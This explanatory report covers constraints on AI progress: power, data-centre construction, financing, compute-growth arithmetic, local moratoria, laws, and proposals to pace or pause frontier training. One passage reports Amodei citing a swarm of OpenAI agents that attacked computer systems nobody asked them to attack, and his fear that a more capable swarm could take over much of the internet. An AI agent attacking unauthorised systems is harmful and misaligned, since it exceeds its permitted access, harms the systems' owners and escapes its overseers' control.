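Electricity has been less of an obstacle than Epoch AI feared. Its 2024 study started from Meta's Llama 3.1, which trained on 16,000 chips that needed 27 megawatts, including cooling and other equipment. A training run on the scale expected for 2030 would be 5,000 times larger. But chips would be about four times as efficient, less precise arithmetic would halve the energy needed, and the run could last three times as long. Together these changes would reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 200 times Llama's. That is roughly 6 gigawatts, or about the output of six large nuclear reactors.

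The study projected that AI data centres in the United States might have about 30 gigawatts of power capacity in total by 2030. OpenAI alone had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, up from 0.6 a year earlier, and forecast a "low double-digit" figure for 2027. A site in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Amazon owns and Anthropic uses has about 1.1 gigawatts and cost $35 billion. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, AI worldwide now uses tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York state, and the power capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. This is slightly faster than the yearly doubling that Epoch AI found for 2019–2025. Even that slower rate would have led to a 9-gigawatt site by 2030.

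The grid takes longer to expand than data centres do. In 2024, new power stations in the United States waited an average of five years for a connection. A transmission line took about ten years to complete, and a large transformer could take two years to arrive. Gas plants and solar farms take less than two years to build, so some companies avoid much of the wait by getting power from plants beside their data centres. They can afford this because Epoch AI estimates that the power equipment and fuel would cost only about 40 percent as much as the chips in 2030. But gas would need more pipelines, and residents may oppose both the power plant and the data centre.

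Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that larger data centres take longer to build. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, but one to two years is more typical for a site of that size, and the largest can take longer. If a company built one site at a time, each ten times as powerful as the last, yearly growth would be tenfold if each site took one year to build, but only about 2.2-fold if each took three.

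Builders are ahead of some of these expectations. The same essay expected Meta's Hyperion site in late 2029 or 2030, but in June 2026, Epoch AI listed it as reaching 3.7 million H100 equivalents by the start of 2028. Even that would be a slight slowdown, because the computing power of the largest site had been doubling every seven months, from 100,000 H100 equivalents in September 2024 to 760,000 in May 2026. At that pace, the largest site would have about 5 million by the start of 2028. Developers can still train larger models by linking several sites.

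### Who pays

Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*. That is almost 1 percent of world output. Spending by the largest cloud companies has grown about 70 percent a year. In June, Epoch AI projected that investment by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. They would then have to fund part of their expansion from savings or outside financing.

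Companies have borrowed heavily to finance AI. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on November 26, warned that AI financing was "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", so that trouble in one market was more likely to spread to others. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the Bank expected the largest cloud companies to issue over $305 billion of bonds during the year, more than twice as much as in 2025 and about 8 percent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. Adding chip makers and data-centre operators brings the total above what the British government borrows. The Bank expects financing needs to grow again in 2027.

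Anthropic's expansion is an example of circular financing. According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), investors committed $34.5 billion to a new company that buys Google-designed chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which profits from the sale of the chips, promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the new company's debt if Anthropic stops paying. Most of the protected debt pays 5.75 percent interest, while the unprotected part pays 8.5 percent, partly because its holders are repaid last. Similar deals guaranteed by Google raised another $15 billion for buildings.

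Epoch AI concluded in August that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth. Anthropic had less than $9 billion in annual revenue when it announced the programme, but investors lent nearly $50 billion towards it. By May its annual revenue had passed $47 billion. This is good evidence that money is available while investors are confident, but the Bank is concerned about what would happen if they lost confidence. If demand for AI fell sharply, Anthropic might stop paying just as Broadcom's chip sales fell and the used chips lost much of their value, so the guarantee would be weakest when the lenders needed it.

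Confidence in AI companies fell in the autumn, and *英國央行:AI借貸激增加劇金融體系風險* (2026), in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報, reports that worries about their prospects contributed to a sharp drop in share prices. The Bank of England says investors have repeatedly changed their minds since July about how much these companies will earn and are unsure how quickly new data centres will be built. Interest rates have also risen, partly because the conflict in the Middle East has pushed up energy prices, so new borrowing costs more.

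Share prices could fall further. The Bank still considered them high by some measures after the drop, and thought they depended heavily on whether technology companies make the profits investors expect.

A fall in share prices has little effect on projects that are already funded. For instance, the lenders financing Anthropic's chips are due to pay out about $24 billion by the summer of 2027 as the hardware arrives. If investors stay nervous, that will probably affect the data centres planned for 2028 and later. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* found that current growth could continue until 2030 but named investor sentiment among the most credible reasons it might not.

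### How much slower spending would matter

Slower growth in spending would only partly slow progress, because spending is one of three sources of growth in effective compute. At recent annual rates of 1.5-fold from hardware, 2.5-fold from spending and threefold from algorithms, effective compute grows a thousandfold in about 2.9 years. If spending grew only 1.2-fold a year, the same gain would take about 4.1 years.

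Algorithms would probably slow down too, since researchers need chips to test new ideas and some improvements appear only in large models. Nobody knows by how much, so the lower two rows of this table are only illustrations:

| What happens | Hardware | Spending | Algorithms | Total growth per year | Years to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent rates continue | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 11.25 times | 2.9 |
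| Spending grows slowly | 1.5 | 1.2 | 3 | 5.4 times | 4.1 |
| Algorithms slow down as well | 1.5 | 1.2 | 2 | 3.6 times | 5.4 |
| Spending stops growing and algorithms slow sharply | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.25 times | 8.5 |

Even the severe slowdown in the last row allows a thousandfold gain every eight or nine years. The same gain would take about 20 years under Moore's law.

The slowdown would also take several years to develop, because companies keep their old chips when they buy new ones. Suppose the world has 100 units of AI compute after a year in which the total tripled, so that 67 of them are new. If spending then stays flat and chips provide 1.5 times as much compute per dollar each year, companies add 100 units in the first year, 150 in the second and 225 in the third. The total still doubles in the first year, then grows 1.75-fold in the second and 1.64-fold in the third. Epoch AI also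 says that a halt in spending growth is no reason to expect a sudden "wall".

The recent pace seems harder to sustain for much longer. Epoch AI calculates that once OpenAI and Anthropic can no longer increase their share of the world's chips, fourfold yearly growth would require investment to more than double each year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, investment would have to exceed $8 trillion in 2030, or nearly 8 percent of today's world output. Nobody would invest that much unless AI had already begun to speed up economic growth.

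### AGI by 2030 or much later

Todd argued in 2025 that because of these limits, either AI will reach AGI by about 2030 or progress will slow sharply. Todd expected a $10 billion training run by 2028. A run ten times larger would cost more than Google, Microsoft or Meta earned in a year, and the next tenfold step would cost trillions. AI chips would use about 4 percent of American electricity by 2028, so another tenfold increase would take 40 percent. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025, but research staff can't keep multiplying forever because the supply of people who can do this work is limited.

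AI development could continue past these limits if AI earned enough to pay for the next round of training, or did enough research to make up for the shortage of researchers. Otherwise, Todd expected growth to slow between 2028 and 2032. Todd considered the two outcomes about equally likely. Todd also thought the annual chance of reaching AGI would peak around 2027, then fall to perhaps a tenth of its 2025 level by the mid-2030s.

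Todd's dates for the slowdown have held up well, and the figures from 2026 also suggest that OpenAI and Anthropic will run short of room to expand around the end of the decade. But slower growth would delay AGI for a long time only if AI were still far from it when the slowdown began. Suppose effective compute grows only 2.25-fold a year after 2030, as in the last row of the table. If AGI needs ten times as much effective compute as developers have in 2030, it arrives in about 2033. If it needs a thousand times as much, it arrives in about 2038, and if it needs a million times as much, in about 2047.

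Todd also seems to overstate how slow progress would become. The leap from GPT-3 to GPT-4 took about two and a half years, and Todd calculates that it would take over 14 years if compute and algorithmic efficiency grew by only 50 percent a year instead of threefold. That is roughly right if effective compute, the product of the two, grows by 50 percent a year. But if each grows by 50 percent, effective compute grows 2.25-fold a year and the leap takes about seven years.

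The argument leaves out ideas that need little compute. Todd says that slower growth in compute and staff makes a new paradigm less likely. That is true of methods that researchers find through large experiments, but not of a method like the one Byrnes expects, which would run on a single graphics card and could come in any decade.

AI's contribution to AI research is the most likely way to avoid the slowdown. Todd's argument is about AI that can contribute meaningfully to this research, which is a lower bar than doing all remote work. METR estimates that AI already accounts for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. But if the self-improvement loop is still too weak to sustain itself, it only multiplies the growth from new chips and staff, so if these grow half as fast, progress eventually slows by half too. To avoid the slowdown, the loop would have to become self-sustaining before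 the money or chips run short.

If it doesn't, people outside the industry might be slow to notice. Existing models would keep getting cheaper and businesses would still be learning to use them, so AI's effect on the economy could grow for years after its abilities had begun to level off. Todd expects such models to be extremely good at well-defined tasks but unable to do long, poorly defined ones. The leading companies would be affected first. Within a year or two, rivals would offer free models almost as good as theirs, their profits would fall, and they would find it harder to pay for the next large training run.

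The chips would still be there, and companies in financial trouble might sell or rent them cheaply. Unused chips would create an overhang, meaning a stock of resources that a later advance could exploit all at once. If a new method as important as the transformer exists, it could then run at full scale almost immediately, so a slowdown on the incremental path would make a sudden jump more likely.

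## Laws, public opposition and deliberate slowdowns

Voters, courts, governments and AI companies themselves could slow progress well before money or chips run short. How much they delay AGI depends on which stage they slow. A ban on new data centres can slow the building of more capable AI. Requiring a licence to sell a model slows only its release, since the developer can go on training the next one. A law that requires a doctor to sign every prescription slows only the use of AI, with an effect similar to the slow business adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

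### Opposition to data centres

By early November 2026, a research group affiliated with the University of Virginia had found more than 300 local moratoria on data centres in force across 45 American states (Hunter, 2026, *Data Center Referenda Expose Rift Between Local Voters and Federal Policy*). These most often last a year. The group recorded 73 new moratoria in June, while *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping* (Davis and Olson, 2026) gives 173 for the same month, up from 8 a year earlier. The two counts evidently use different records.

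On November 3, voters approved 33 of the 34 ballot measures that restricted data centres and rejected all 13 that favoured them. In a March Gallup poll, 71 percent of American adults opposed an AI data centre in their area. Their main reasons were water and energy use, followed by the effects on daily life, electricity bills and pollution. A developer might overcome some of these objections by paying for its own power and water supply, but that would not reassure people who fear AI itself.

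States have begun to act too. In July, New York paused new data centres that need more than 50 megawatts, the first statewide moratorium, according to Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026). Maine's legislature had approved an 18-month pause, but the governor vetoed it. More states may impose moratoria, because 12 of the 34 governors elected in November support them or bans, according to ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026). A federal law that President Trump signed on December 3 speeds up infrastructure permits, but data centres seldom need federal permits, so states and towns keep most of their power over them.

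Local data center bans have hardly slowed construction so far. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* reports that they have held up 2.3 gigawatts of capacity, compared with 38 gigawatts due to come online in 2027. Many towns passed moratoria as a precaution, when no project was pending. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gives a broader count, reporting that local opposition blocked or delayed 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Opponents can also stop a project without a moratorium, for instance by persuading a council to refuse a permit, which may explain much of the difference.

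The delayed 2.3 gigawatts are about 6 percent of the capacity due in 2027. The world's stock of AI computing power recently tripled in a year, and at that pace, losing 6 percent of a year's new capacity would delay growth by about two weeks. If opponents kept half of a year's new chips from running, the stock would double instead of tripling, and would end the year about four and a half months behind. Companies could avoid part of that delay by building in other states or countries. They could also put research ahead of serving customers, since the same chips can do both. Local opposition would then slow the use of AI more than its development.

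### Laws, export controls and a lawsuit

Most AI laws apply once a company offers its model to others. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. The European Commission can order a model off the market, but the Act exempts research and development done before a model goes on the market. China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI require security assessments for some services offered to the public and exempt systems that a developer doesn't offer to the public. If either law delayed a model's launch, the company could still use the model to help build its successor.

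California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents. Developers don't need permission under the law to train a model. These duties to publish and report may make developers more careful, but they take little time compared with the months spent on training.

Export controls affect the development of more capable AI, but only in some countries. Since 2022, the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, and has changed the list of permitted chips several times. While chips are scarce, a chip that a Chinese company can't buy will probably go to someone else, perhaps an American AI company. The controls can therefore slow China without delaying the world's first AGI. They could still make a deliberate slowdown easier, because a company with a longer lead can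 give up more of it to work on safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists three bills that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supports for restraining China: MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

The most direct legal challenge to building AI came on November 12, when Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want the court to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity. The filing alone doesn't oblige the companies to stop, and even a complete victory would leave Chinese developers free to continue.

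### Restrictions for security

In April, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, which slowed only the model's release. About two months later, the company put Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, on general sale, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic's own researchers didn't have to wait, so the restriction widened the gap between what the company had and what the public could see.

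In early December, the *New York Times* reported that the US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography. Their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the methods that protect the internet. In a joint statement on December 5, the companies announced no pause but said they had restricted access to the findings. Such a request limits one use of AI, and it would slow work on better models only if governments extended it to research on AI itself.

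### Calls for a slower pace

Some of the strongest calls for a slowdown now come from people who build AI. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help create the tools to slow development if that became necessary (Fortune, 2026). The signatories include Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, but the request doesn't commit any of them to slowing down.

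In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should improve their models more slowly. One of his reasons was that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer. The other was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei worried that a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

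His plan had three steps. AI companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first. Evaluators can check whether a company keeps a promise to slow down, but Anthropic had not promised to slow down by any particular amount. Amodei also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

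Christiano went further in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), saying that AI companies should pause further progress on algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. If a company delays using a dangerously capable model for safety reasons and a rival state steals it, that state can use it at once, and the company can no longer slow down without falling behind. Christiano therefore wants security in place before the most rapid progress starts. He sees a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. He recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking as a private citizen, so his proposal doesn't bind the company.

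Christiano's work underlies much of the gradualist case, but he sees very little chance of making the transition "in a way that looks smooth" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*). This is compatible with his earlier view, since a trend without jumps can still be very steep.

### What the companies have promised

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. The organisers of a November statement that called the company unsafe cited this decision, according to *The Next Web*. At the end of November, the company announced two smaller steps. It is delaying pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). It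 will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve future models. Anthropic calls this waiting period an experiment.

These steps affect the building of more capable AI, but Anthropic chose them and can reverse them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a federal law that would go further. It would require tests and outside evaluators, and let the government block dangerous training runs and internal uses of a model as well as releases. A much more capable model would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before it could help develop its successors. Amodei wants states to remain free to set stricter rules. Mowshowitz agrees, but some in American politics want federal law to override state laws.

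Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project has estimated what such waiting periods would achieve. The figures in Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, are medians from a model with wide uncertainty:

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
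| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

By contrast, Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining causes a median delay of only two to three days in the model, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The delay is so short because research continues during those weeks, so the run can start with better methods.

A waiting period works differently because it applies each time a new model enters the self-improvement loop. It puts a lower limit on what Ord calls the generation time. With a 90-day wait, for example, the newest model could contribute to its successor at most about four times a year. Developers could still do research with older models during the wait. Lifland's estimates also assume that the wait applies throughout the takeoff, and that the longer wait applies to every small improvement.

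The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day promise hopelessly inadequate. He optimistically assumes that six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement takes off, and even then the waits would total only 84 days. His criticism of the amount of time gained is fair, but the experiment may still be useful practice for a longer wait, as Lifland points out.

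### What governments have agreed

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. For now, this is a plan for negotiations and requires nothing of developers. Disclosure and independent checks would not slow development by themselves, but countries would need similar measures to verify a later agreement to slow it.

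The United States and China have begun sharing information. Amodei welcomes their hotline for reporting AI incidents. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that after talks in Shenzhen in November, President Trump said the two countries had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. In its own account, China said they should keep AI under human control. Neither statement limits training, chips or research.

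### Rivals and small leads

Amodei says American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best models with freely downloadable weights trailed the best public closed models by about three months in early December. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, no law can reliably recall every copy. Restrictions on the release of closed models may therefore keep a capability out of circulation for only a few months.

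A small lead also limits how long one country can slow down safely. Suppose the leader is nine months ahead of a rival that continues at full speed. If the leader stops completely, the rival catches up in nine months. If it continues at half speed, the rival catches up in 18 months, but by then the leader has made nine months of progress. In both cases the slowdown has delayed the leader's progress by nine months.

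Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China allows. He and his colleagues therefore want the United States to pause AI research now, which would also show China that it is serious, and then negotiate a joint slowdown. If negotiations failed, they would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without letting China win. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first. The two disagree largely about how long the safety work will take. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but Lifland thinks that would be too short.

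A company could also pause on its own and resume if its rivals kept going. Geoffrey Irving argues in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) that this would hurt the company less than critics assume, because it can move its staff to safety research and products instead of dismissing them. It can also define the pause in terms of its existing teams, without negotiating a definition that suits everyone. Irving acknowledges that companies find it hard to make commitments that depend on ambiguous evidence about what their rivals are doing.

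Commercial pressure works against all these plans. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown, and doubts that the industry should police itself. Investors haven't punished Anthropic so far. Its shares rose 15.9 percent on the day it announced the six-week delay. However, one day's price change is weak evidence, and a year-long pause would cost far more revenue.

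### How a pause could lead to a jump

A pause on training could make later progress more abrupt. Suppose a developer trains one large model a year. At the growth rates estimated by Genewein and colleagues, each model has 11.25 times the effective compute of the last. If the developer skips a year while chips and ideas keep accumulating, the next model can use two years' growth and have about 127 times the effective compute of the last one. People would miss the intermediate model, which would have helped them anticipate the new one.

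The size of the step depends on what else stops during the year:

| What stops for a year | Next model's effective compute, compared with the last one | Lasting delay |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs only | 127 times | None |
| Large training runs and research on algorithms | 42 times | About 5 months |
| Both of these, and growth in spending on chips | 17 times | About 10 months |

In the first case, the new model is exactly where the old trend would have put it, so it isn't a discontinuity by AI Impacts' measure. The pause would postpone AGI only if AGI would otherwise have arrived during that year. In the last case, only the improvement in chips adds to the usual yearly step. The table slightly understates that step, because companies would keep their old chips as they bought new ones.

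Defenders of a pause can reply that large training runs are one of the main reasons companies buy chips. If no company is allowed to start one, some investors will stop paying for data centres, and the autumn's fall in AI share prices suggests they may be easily put off. Spending wouldn't collapse, though, since companies also need chips to serve their existing customers. Progress on algorithms would probably slow as well, because some improvements show their full value only in large models. A pause on large runs alone would therefore leave a smaller overhang than the first row implies, and would cause some lasting delay.

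A pause also gives safety researchers time. Amodei thinks this would have helped little in 2023, when models were too weak to show the relevant dangers, but he calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". A large step with good safety methods could be less dangerous than several small ones without them. However, methods tested on today's models may fail on one with 127 times the effective compute, and the pause would have prevented the intermediate model on which researchers could have discovered this.

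Developers needn't use all their stored resources at once. A government could require them to take the 127-fold increase in four steps of about 3.4-fold each, with tests after each step. This would work only if the controls stayed in force after the pause ended, when companies would have the most to gain from ignoring them. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks a halt is unlikely to last extremely long, because people wouldn't forget about something so valuable. If she is right, there would be strong pressure to use the idle resources quickly.

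Measures that slow the supply of chips and electricity are more likely to keep progress gradual, because they leave developers with less to stockpile. Local bans on data centres can do this if companies respond by buying fewer chips, but not if they store the chips in warehouses. A waiting period also keeps each advance small, because developers still build each model and can study it before using it to speed up their research. The AI Futures Project favours a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research. This would slow the feedback loop in which AI speeds up its own development while leaving chips free for customers, but a company could switch those chips to research as soon as the cap ended. Under restrictions on release, developers would still see gradual progress, but everyone else would see larger jumps between models.

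All these controls would be much less effective against a method that needed as little computing power as the one Byrnes expects. A long slowdown in the training of large models would also give researchers more time to find such a method before the current approach reached AGI.
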